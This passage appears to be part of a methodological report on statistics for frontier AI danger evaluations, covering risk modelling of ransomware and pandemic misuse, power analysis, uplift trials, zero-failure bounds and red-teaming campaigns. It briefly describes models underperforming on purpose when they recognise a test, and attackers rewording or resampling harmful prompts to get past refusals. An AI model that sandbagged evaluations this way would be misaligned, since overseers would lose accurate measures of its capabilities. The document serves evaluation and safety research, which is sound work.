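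That calculation assumes that 80 is exactly the right mark, but nobody knows whether it is. If the evaluator's uncertainty about the mark has a standard deviation of 6 points, the combined standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points, and the prior crossing probability rises to 21%.

When models are released irregularly, the evaluator can predict scores from general capability instead of release date. The evaluator plots past models' scores in each category against an index of general capability and uses the trend to estimate the new model's score. Extra training in one subject can put a model well above the trend, so the evaluator should ask the developer what the training included and widen the estimate's error range if the answer is vague.

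Expert forecasts can help where there are few past scores, but they can be badly out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 biosecurity and biology experts predicted AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later testing found that it already had. The paper infers that experts consistently underestimate progress in their own fields, but one forecast is weak evidence for such a general claim. Still, it is a good reason to show forecasters the latest results before asking for their estimates.

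A forecast may also estimate a different quantity from the one in the table. The panel in the study by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years if current practices continue. That figure covers all AI systems and counts only harm that actually happens, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold.

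### Severity

To estimate severity, an evaluator can write out one scenario as a chain of steps and put a number on each. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often someone starts the chain by the probability that they complete it and the harm if they do. They first assume attackers have no AI, then estimate how each number would change if attackers had a model that could pass certain benchmark tasks. The resulting increase in the product is the risk the model adds.

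*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. The estimates without AI were as follows.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
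| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 6.4% | Built up from separate steps |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the best estimates gives losses of about $102 million a year. Estimating even one entry, such as the number of gangs, takes a lot of judgement. The researchers began with 700 criminal groups that use rented ransomware and assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size. They kept the 40% that target businesses this small, then the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt files, then the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. That left about nine, which they rounded to ten. They said their sources disagreed about how many gangs both steal and encrypt files.

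They estimated the chance of success at each stage of the attack, assuming the earlier stages had worked. For instance, they gave a gang a 65% chance of spreading through the victim's network and an 80% chance of encrypting the data and blocking its recovery.

The $102 million is the annual loss without AI, while severity is the loss a model adds. A model that doubled the success rate and changed nothing else would add $102 million a year.

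Righetti's model concerns a far worse event, an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people after a lone attacker or tiny group releases a virus. It has six parameters: the number of people of each type, the share who could make the virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try, the probability that the release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti then supposes that AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan.

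With AI, the estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and the central estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and made their own estimates. They also estimated 2,000 deaths a year without AI, but 8,000 (550 to 250,000) with it. These estimates all exclude states and larger groups, so Righetti suggests treating them as a lower bound on total biological risk.

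Both models give harm per year, but the table needs the harm from one wrong release, so the evaluator has to estimate how long the mistake would last. If a crossing adds 12,000 expected deaths a year and the developer would take three months to notice and add safeguards, the severity is 3,000 expected deaths. If the developer has published the weights, the harm could continue for years. In either case, the harm could be smaller if attackers already had another equally capable model.

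The rows also need a common unit, and the choice of unit can matter more than anything else in the table. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with roughly $100 billion, or about $8 million per death. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a scale that put more than a million deaths at the same level as more than $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death, though they acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. Switching from one rate to the other would change the weight of biology relative to financial cybercrime about eightyfold.

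### Are these figures just guesses?

Estimates of likelihood and severity rest largely on judgment, more so in biology than in cyber. Murray and colleagues could check their ransomware model against reported payments. Under the model, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms if every criminal in the business earned as much as the gangs it covers. The reported global total for 2024 was $813 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that nobody can check a biological model this way, because the outcomes it describes have not happened.

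The weakest estimate in Righetti's model is the share of capable people who would try to start an epidemic in a given year. One method, based on how many people hold relevant extreme beliefs, gave a lower bound of between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million. Surveyed experts and forecasters estimated 1 to 100 per million for laboratory biologists. Righetti settled on 0.3 per million for that group, with a range from 0.03 to 3 that testing AI models will not narrow.

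Any division of the budget implies severities, even when the evaluator declines to estimate them. Suppose an evaluator gives 20 expert days each to biology and cyber, with a prior crossing probability of 5% for biology and 20% for cyber. If effort is supposed to be proportional to expected loss, the equal split implies that a missed crossing in biology is four times as bad as one in cyber, a ratio the evaluator may never have considered.

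*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) makes a similar point about safeguards. A company that doesn't state how much risk it will accept still sets a level through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders find that level hard to examine. All 12 companies in the study scored below 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate.

An evaluator can't avoid guessing, as this reply shows, but the guesses may still be poor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. An evaluator can instead try the low and high ends of each range and see whether the division of the budget changes much, as a later section does for six categories. If biology gets the most expert time even at the low end of its severity range, the exact figure hardly matters. If not, rough bands a factor of ten wide would probably work as well as a precise-looking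 estimate.

### Cost

A cost entry should list the resources needed only once separately from those needed for each new data point. It should give both in tokens, hours and days, and add prices only for comparison.

| Work | Main cost paid once | Cost of each data point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RNA design test | Up to about 170 hours from 57 people, for a human baseline | Up to 1 million tokens per attempt |
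| Anthropic's planning exercise | Writing the scenario | 16 hours of a biologist's time per plan, plus a language-model specialist and graders |
| Laboratory uplift trial by Hong and colleagues | Setting up the laboratory and tasks | 156 scheduled hours per participant |
| Ransomware estimates by Murray and colleagues | Building the risk model | 50 estimates from each expert in each round |

If tokens cost $20 per million and a biologist costs $150 an hour, one RNA attempt costs at most $20 and one plan costs $2,400 before anyone grades it. The human baseline adds a large upfront cost to the RNA test, which Anthropic should spread over every model it compares with the baseline.

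Filling in the table also takes time from the same experts. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate how AI would change the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. Each had to supply 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, attend a workshop and then revise the answers, a process that takes weeks or months. An evaluator with a month before release can't do this for 30 categories. They would have to do it between releases and update only the entries that each new model affects.

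Murray and colleagues asked fewer questions by skipping any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, because AI can't raise that rate much. Even a perfect model would only raise it from 85% to 100%, a relative increase of less than a fifth.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Language models may therefore be good enough for a first draft of the probabilities, but human experts should still estimate the number of attackers and the damage, especially because these differences multiply. For the whole ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in losses were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times larger.

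### Recording ranges

Murray and colleagues asked experts for four numbers per estimate: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. An evaluator can use the same format throughout the table and note the source of each entry.

| Entry | Low | Best | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior crossing probability | 14% | 21% | 31% | Scores rising by 3, 4 or 5 points a month |
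| Deaths per year after a crossing | 1,200 | 14,000 | 305,000 | Righetti's model, including about 2,000 deaths expected without AI |
| Expert hours for a planning exercise | 80 | 100 | 160 | The last one took 80; the rest allows for repeats |

Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, makes the result look more uncertain than it is. For the ransomware scenario, with the success rate held at 6.4%, this gives a range of $1.7 million to $2.4 billion a year. The truth would be at either end only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues instead draw thousands of random values from each range and multiply those. A quick approximation, which treats the errors as independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, narrows the range to between about $7 million and $600 million.

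Calculating expected loss requires the mean, not the median, and the mean can be much higher when the range is lopsided. Righetti's central estimate of 14,000 deaths is a median. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times as high, because a few very deadly possibilities pull it up.

A narrow interval can make an estimate look more certain than it is. The 21.5% estimate from Saeri and colleagues has a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but that interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts could disagree far more widely, and the average itself could be wrong.

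For the same reason, evaluators should keep each expert's answers as well as the average. When Righetti's survey asked whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, the answers formed two clusters. If half a panel says 5% and the other half says 95%, the average is 50%, which nobody on the panel believes. Evaluators who record both clusters can see the disagreement, and spending an hour finding out the reason for it may be more useful than a third round of estimates.

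## Choosing sample sizes with power analysis

An evaluator who knows the cost of each data point still has to decide how many to collect, usually with power analysis. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect is present. A test with 80% power to detect a crossing misses one crossing in five, a false clearance rate of 20%.

### Comparing two event rates

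Suppose one model produces the worrying result at rate p₁ and another at rate p₂. The evaluator runs n trials on each and compares the observed rates. The standard error of the observed difference is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

In a one-sided 5% test, the evaluator declares a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Two identical models would produce a gap that large 5% of the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors past that cut-off, or 2.49 in total. Solving for n gives:

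n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the evaluator needs 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 3,700 trials per model. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes the same number. If an expert needs five minutes to grade each transcript, grading both models' transcripts takes more than 600 hours. Detecting a halved rate takes far fewer trials when the event is common.

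| Change in event rate | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 44 |
| 10% to 5% | 340 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 37,000 |

Often the budget fixes the sample size, n, and the evaluator has to calculate what effect the test can detect. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a test with a given sample size would detect with the chosen power. With 500 trials per model and a starting rate of 1%, the minimum detectable effect is a rise to about 3.3%. If a rise to 2% would already be dangerous, the evaluator should find more trials or a different test, because a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence against a rise that small.

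The evaluator can also choose which error to hold to 5%. With 3,700 trials per model and a feared rise from 0.5% to 1%, flagging the new model when the observed rise exceeds 0.33 percentage points gives 5% false alarms and 20% false clearances. Lowering the threshold to 0.17 points gives 20% false alarms and 5% false clearances with the same number of trials. The convention of a 5% test with 80% power comes from research, where people mostly want to avoid reporting effects that don't exist. For a severe category, the lower threshold usually makes more sense.

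### New questions and repeated runs

The formula assumes independent trials, but evaluators often run the same question many times. If a model nearly always fails a question, a tenth run adds little information to the first nine. The *design effect* measures this loss and equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

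If the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is one third. Running each of 100 questions ten times then has a design effect of 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4, so the 1,000 runs give the same precision as 250 independent trials. No number of reruns of those 100 questions would give more precision than 300 independent trials.

For rare events, ρ depends on how the risk is spread across questions. If every question has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer on each run, ρ is zero and a rerun is as informative as a new question. If 1% of questions produce one every time and the rest never do, ρ is one and reruns add no information. A small pilot with several runs per question can help tell these cases apart.

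Reruns can still be good value because they cost little. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per question is √[(cost of a question ÷ cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]. If an expert charges $200 to write a question, a run costs $2 and ρ is one third, that is about 14 runs per question.

Much current practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The even spread of difficulty above is Miller's example. The paper also covers questions that share material, such as several about one passage. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Accounting for the overlap made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A virology set with ten questions on each virus could have the same problem.

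Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. Some questions are hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation. In one of his examples, where answers don't vary between runs, detecting a three-point difference in average score with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test takes 969 questions. In another, where answers do vary and there are 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to make scores steadier, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

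The statistical methods were decades old, and later work has mostly refined them or made them easier to use. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes clustered standard errors and power for evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several newer results, including Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

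Some researchers now publish the smallest effects their tests could have detected. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents leak private information, gives minimum detectable effects of 11.7 points for its main test of 117 cases and 17.2 points for a second test of 50. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports 320 model calls but bases every inference on 16 independent units. Developers could add the minimum detectable effect and the number of independent units to each row of a system card with almost no extra work.

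### What the largest uplift trials could detect

In an uplift trial, each participant usually counts as one trial, so high power requires many participants. The two largest randomised trials of 2025 and 2026 on dangerous capabilities each had about 155 people. Hong and colleagues ran one in a biology laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, which RAND, an American research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The table compares them with the smaller computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues. The table's last column applies the formula above, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test.

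| Study | Participants | Result | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | A rise from 6.6% to about 20% |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of varying skill, attacking test systems | Mostly no significant uplift | About 20 points if 40% succeed without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | About 1.8 times, judging by the width of the interval |

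Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded unaided, their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. But the trial was more sensitive to a rise in percentage points than they had planned. They designed it to detect a rise of 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%, with 90% power, and at the baseline they observed, it had about 98% power to detect a rise of that many points.

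Whether the difference in percentage points or the ratio matters more depends on the threshold. The number of extra people who could do harm depends on the difference. But if the trial's tasks were stricter than what an attacker needs, the ratio may carry over better to real attacks. An evaluator should choose the scale before the trial and calculate power for several baselines. Hong and colleagues had forecasts of 12% and 27% from experts and experienced forecasters, which would have given about 77% power, but even those forecasts were too high.

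Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 500 people. Measuring something that happens more often would take fewer people. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them. In a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that the language models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These results are better evidence of some uplift than the final completions are, although they measure progress toward making a virus rather than success in making one.

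In the cyber trial, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to complete the easiest attack, compared with 5 points for more technical participants. If half the participants were novices and 10% of them would have succeeded unaided, the trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 22 points or more in that group. The 18-point estimate could therefore be a real and worrying effect or mostly noise. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

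These results also went out of date quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent, solved the same challenges in under an hour each, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total, using models available in April 2026. In biology, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the models in the 2025 laboratory trial made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. More participants would have made the 2025 estimates more precise, but the estimates would still be out of date.

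According to METR (2026), the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. This seems right for models that a developer can restrict after release, but not for models whose weights are published.

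Smaller trials may fit a release schedule but can miss very large effects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used a new model, Beam, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and ten used Kimi K3. One Beam user and two Kimi users scored above zero. For Beam's users to do significantly better than Kimi's, at least seven of them would have had to score above zero. If Beam enabled half of all novices to score above zero, a group of ten would include seven or more such people only 17% of the time. Beam's developer acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant but used it as one input to its risk assessment.

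Small samples are common in this field. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes earlier studies with 15 teams, 30 experts and 8 people, none of which found significant uplift. Because the samples were so small, these findings are weak evidence that the models were safe.

### Testing many categories

Power that is adequate for one category can be too low to catch every crossing when a model has crossed thresholds in several. If a model has crossed three thresholds and the tests are independent with 80% power each, the evaluator catches all three crossings only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Raising that to 80% would require about 93% power in each category, which takes about 56% more trials. Every category would need the increase because the evaluator doesn't know which thresholds the model has crossed.

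This matters most when a single missed crossing would be intolerable. If the losses simply add up, the average number of misses (0.6) and the categories they fall in matter more.

Tests often aren't independent, because the same team uses the same elicitation methods in several categories. If one flaw in those methods caused all the misses, the evaluator would catch all three crossings 80% of the time and miss all three 20% of the time. If the tests were independent, the chance of missing all three would be 0.8%.

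Researchers who run many tests usually correct for the number of tests, because false alarms accumulate. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by that number. With 30 categories, each test must meet a level of about 0.17%. A test designed for 80% power at the 5% level has only 33% power at this stricter level, so its false clearance rate rises from 20% to 67%. If the model has crossed three of the 30 thresholds, the correction reduces the average number of false alarms from 1.35 to less than 0.05 but increases the average number of missed crossings from 0.6 to 2.

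At the screening stage, where a false alarm only leads to more testing, the correction is usually not worth the loss of power. It is better to leave the screen uncorrected and retest whatever it flags on fresh questions. If the evaluator needs the correction, running about 2.3 times as many trials would restore the lost power.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a real example of the loss. The study covered fewer models than planned, which reduced its power. Its recalculated power for the main effect was 73% at the 5% level but 54% at the strictest level its correction for multiple tests required.

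A stricter standard for a single test has the same effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. A trial with 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% level has only about 50% power at the 0.5% level. The stricter level is reasonable for a paper claiming that AI improves people's performance, but using it to decide when to add safeguards would let through many more models that are dangerous.

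Correction suits some other aims better. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) used Bonferroni correction to limit false discoveries while searching language models for hidden biases. Correction can also protect against false clearance if the evaluator reverses the test and assumes each threshold has been crossed unless the evidence shows otherwise. The 5% significance level then limits false clearances, so correcting for 30 tests makes clearance harder and false alarms more common.

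### Dividing trials to estimate an average

Neyman allocation is the standard statistical rule for dividing a sample among groups to estimate their weighted average as precisely as possible for a given cost. A group with weight W, standard deviation S and n trials, each costing c, contributes W²S²/n to the variance of the estimate. The variance is lowest for a given budget when one more dollar would reduce it by the same amount in every group, which makes n proportional to W × S / √c. The evaluator therefore runs more trials in groups with more weight, more variable results or cheaper trials.

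In the cyber and biology example, with equal weights, suppose a cyber run costs $2 and an expert-graded biology trial costs $100. The evaluator expects event rates of 50% in cyber and 0.5% in biology, so the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. With $20,000, Neyman allocation gives about 5,000 cyber runs and 100 biology trials.

This is the best way to estimate the average event rate, but a poor way to decide whether the model has crossed either threshold. Ten runs were nearly enough to tell whether it had crossed the cyber threshold, while 100 biology trials would miss a model over the biology threshold 61% of the time. Cutting cyber to 100 runs would free enough budget for 98 more biology trials and reduce the miss rate to 37%.

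A larger weight for biology would rightly shift trials toward it, but the formula still has no term for the distance between a category's likely result and its threshold. A high average in one category also can't make up for failing to detect a threshold crossing in another. Neyman allocation is more useful within a category, such as for estimating how often a model succeeds across easy, medium and hard intrusion tasks.

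### Correcting an automated grader with a few expert labels

Many trials are expensive only because an expert has to grade them. A language model can grade thousands of transcripts, but its systematic errors don't average out. If it flags too many answers as dangerous, grading more transcripts makes the estimated rate more precise but still too high. To correct this, the evaluator can have experts grade a random sample of the same transcripts, then add the average difference on that sample (expert grade minus model grade) to the model's rate on all the transcripts. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*.

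Suppose an automated grader flags 30% of 10,000 transcripts, and experts read 400 chosen at random. Among those 400, the grader wrongly flagged 14 and missed 6. The correction is (6 − 14)/400, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated rate is 28%. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 for the expert labels alone. Without the grader, experts would need to label about 1,400 transcripts to get the same precision, so using it saves about 80 hours of reading at five minutes per transcript.

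The gain depends on how much of the variation the grader explains, and overall agreement can be misleading about that. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), two graders agree on 90 of 100 items, passing 85 and failing 5. Of the other ten, each grader fails five that the other passes. If one of them is the expert, the other misses half of the items the expert would fail. When an event occurs in 1% of transcripts and the grader is wrong on 1%, the correction adds almost no precision. Evaluators should also have experts grade a new sample for each new model, because a grader's mistakes may change with the answers it grades.

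When events are rare, the evaluator can estimate their rate more precisely by sampling a larger share of the transcripts that the grader flags. Suppose the grader flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts, half of them correctly, and 0.2% of the unflagged transcripts contain events it missed. A random sample of 400 would include only about 12 flagged transcripts. Neyman allocation, which suits this case because the goal is a single overall rate, would assign about 100 expert labels to flagged transcripts and 300 to the others. After weighting each group by its true size, the standard error falls from about 0.65 percentage points to 0.29.

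The result depends heavily on the unflagged group, where about 19 of the 9,700 answers are dangerous. More than half the time, experts who read 300 of the 9,700 would find no dangerous answers.

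## What a test with no observed failures can prove

Suppose the experts read those 300 unflagged transcripts and find nothing dangerous. The observed rate is zero, and the usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, as if the estimate were exact. But the 9,700 unflagged transcripts could still include about 95 dangerous ones, so the evaluator needs a different way to calculate the uncertainty.

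### The zero-failure bound

If each trial produces the worrying result with probability p, the probability that none of n independent trials produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *zero-failure bound* is the value of p for which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 trials without the event, for example, the event rate could still be about 3%.

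Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a given rate with 95% confidence.

| Event rate to rule out | Clean trials, one category | Grading time at five minutes each | Clean trials in each of 30 categories, joint guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | 637 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours | 6,394 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours | About 64,000 |

Very small tests rule out very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, reports several tasks with no damage in 8 runs and a few with none in 16. The true rates could still be as high as 37% and 21%. (These limits are slightly wider than the formula above gives, because they come from two-sided intervals.)

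*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also uses the 2,995 figure, to check that a detector of AI-written text rarely flags human writing. The paper includes warnings that also apply here. The evaluator has to fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good requires a different method. The trials also have to be independent, and trials that share an author or a template may not be. The 95% confidence level is also not the probability that the model is safe.

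The probability that a model is over the threshold after a clean test also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Suppose a model over the threshold produces a failure in 1% of trials and a model below it never does. After 299 clean trials, an evaluator who began with a 50% probability that the model was over the threshold should lower it to about 5%. One who began at 5% should lower it to about 0.3%.

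### One guarantee for thirty categories

A developer may want to state with 95% confidence that the event rate is below 1% in all 30 categories at once. Running 299 trials in each category is not enough. If the true rate were 1% in every category, at least one of the 30 tests would show no events 79% of the time.

With the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator instead solves (1 − 0.01)ⁿ = 0.05/30, which gives 637 trials per category. The total rises from 8,970 trials to 19,110. Dividing the permitted error by 30 only about doubles the total because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of that error.

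A joint guarantee is worth the extra 338 trials per category when one decision depends on all the categories and a single false clearance would be intolerable. The clearest case is publishing a model's weights, which the developer can't undo. When each category has its own safeguards and the losses simply add up, those trials would usually do more good in the few categories with the largest expected loss.

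An evaluator can use fewer trials if they are confident that the model has crossed the danger threshold in at most three categories. Only those categories can produce a false clearance, so the evaluator can divide the 5% by three. This takes 408 trials per category, but the guarantee holds only if the assumption of at most three is correct.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

The zero-failure bound describes one model at a time. Kaur compares a dangerous model with an acceptable one using a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a clean run if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of a clean run if it is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a ratio near zero means it provided strong evidence against danger.

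In Kaur's main comparison, the acceptable model still produces the event, but half as often as the dangerous one. The ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With n = 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of p = 0.1%, it is 0.77, so a run with no failures would be only weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

| Cut in the odds of danger | Dangerous rate 1% | Dangerous rate 0.1% | Dangerous rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
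| By half | 138 trials | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| To a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| To a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

These numbers depend on how often an acceptable model produces the event. If it never does, cutting the odds to a tenth at a 1% rate takes 230 trials instead of 458. In the earlier biology example, 100 clean trials lowered the probability of a crossing from 5% to about 3%. If a model below the threshold also produced a complete protocol, but half as often as one above it, the same result would have lowered the probability only to 3.9%.

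The losses and the prior determine how far a clean result must lower the odds of danger before release makes sense. Suppose a false clearance is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the odds start even, a clean result must cut them to a hundredth, which takes 915 trials at a 1% failure rate. If the probability of danger starts at 5%, about 330 trials are enough.

Rearranging the formula shows that, with a budget of N trials, a test can halve the odds only if the dangerous rate is at least about 1.4/N. With 100,000 automated trials, that minimum is about one event in 72,000 trials. With 200 expert-graded trials, it is 0.7%, which is higher than the 0.5% event rate in the biology example.

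Kaur applied the arithmetic to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the largest suite would show no failures 12% of the time, and AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would show none 59% of the time. At 0.01%, even the largest would show none 81% of the time. The audit checks only the size of each suite, using its number of prompts and assumed failure rates. One suite measures needless refusals and another is a multiple-choice quiz, so adding questions would not make either a test of whether a model can help build a weapon.

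Kaur finds that when the dangerous rate is 1%, seeing no harmful answers in 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as seeing one. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers. In a test of this size, the dangerous rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for one harmful answer to point towards danger and still be weaker evidence than none.

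### Better procedures and positive controls

The same formula works when the trial is a whole red-teaming campaign. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. An evaluator would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get the same ratio from a question set that dangerous models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models fail on 0.05%. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but they show why spending money on a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can be worth far more than spending it on extra prompts.

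A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough by itself. If a campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign has a ratio of 0.67, and if it succeeds against 90% of both, a failure is no evidence. This could easily happen if the grader counts textbook chemistry as dangerous help. Red teams often report attack success rates, which leave out the acceptable models and so can't reveal the problem.

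To find out how often a procedure catches a dangerous model, the evaluator needs a *positive control*, which is a model already known to have the capability. The testers examine it in the same way as the new model, preferably without knowing which is which. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

Controls take days from the same budget as everything else, and a few runs give only a rough answer. If nine of ten campaigns against the control succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 61%. At that rate, and with the same 10% for acceptable models, a failed campaign against the new model has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 instead of 0.11. A rough answer is still valuable, because if all ten campaigns against the control fail, the evaluator learns that the test is probably useless before spending the rest of the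 budget on it.

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra missed a Critical cyber capability that OpenAI's own tests had found, which made them close to an accidental positive control. If Irregular ran the same challenges on another model and again saw no successful attack on a hardened target, that would be weak evidence that the model was below Critical.

There may be no suitable control for a threshold that no model has crossed. The evaluator could ask a human expert to answer in the model's place and check that the graders recognise the answers as dangerous. This tests the questions and the grading but not the elicitation. If the new model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, a control that does not underperform will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

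### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies only to the kind of trial the evaluator ran. If all the questions are single messages in English, 2,995 clean trials don't limit the failure rate in long conversations in another language. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 opening messages from real chatbot users. On one measure, prompts within a benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18, compared with about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real messages. This gap is a smaller problem for misuse than it sounds, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most of the messages came from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

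Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to reword harmful questions without trying to trick the target. The paper estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million attempts. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. An attacker who tries different wordings can therefore succeed more often than the average rate that the evaluator measured.

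Attackers can also ask the same question many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

A clean test result gives less assurance against an attacker who can try many times. After 299 clean trials, the success rate could still be 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, a clean test cannot rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator ran trials. To show that the attacker's chance is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 58 times as many clean trials as the attacker makes attempts, or around 5,800 trials for 100 attempts. This calculation assumes that the attacker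 can recognise a correct answer, which is often untrue in biology but usually true in cyber, where running the code shows whether it works.

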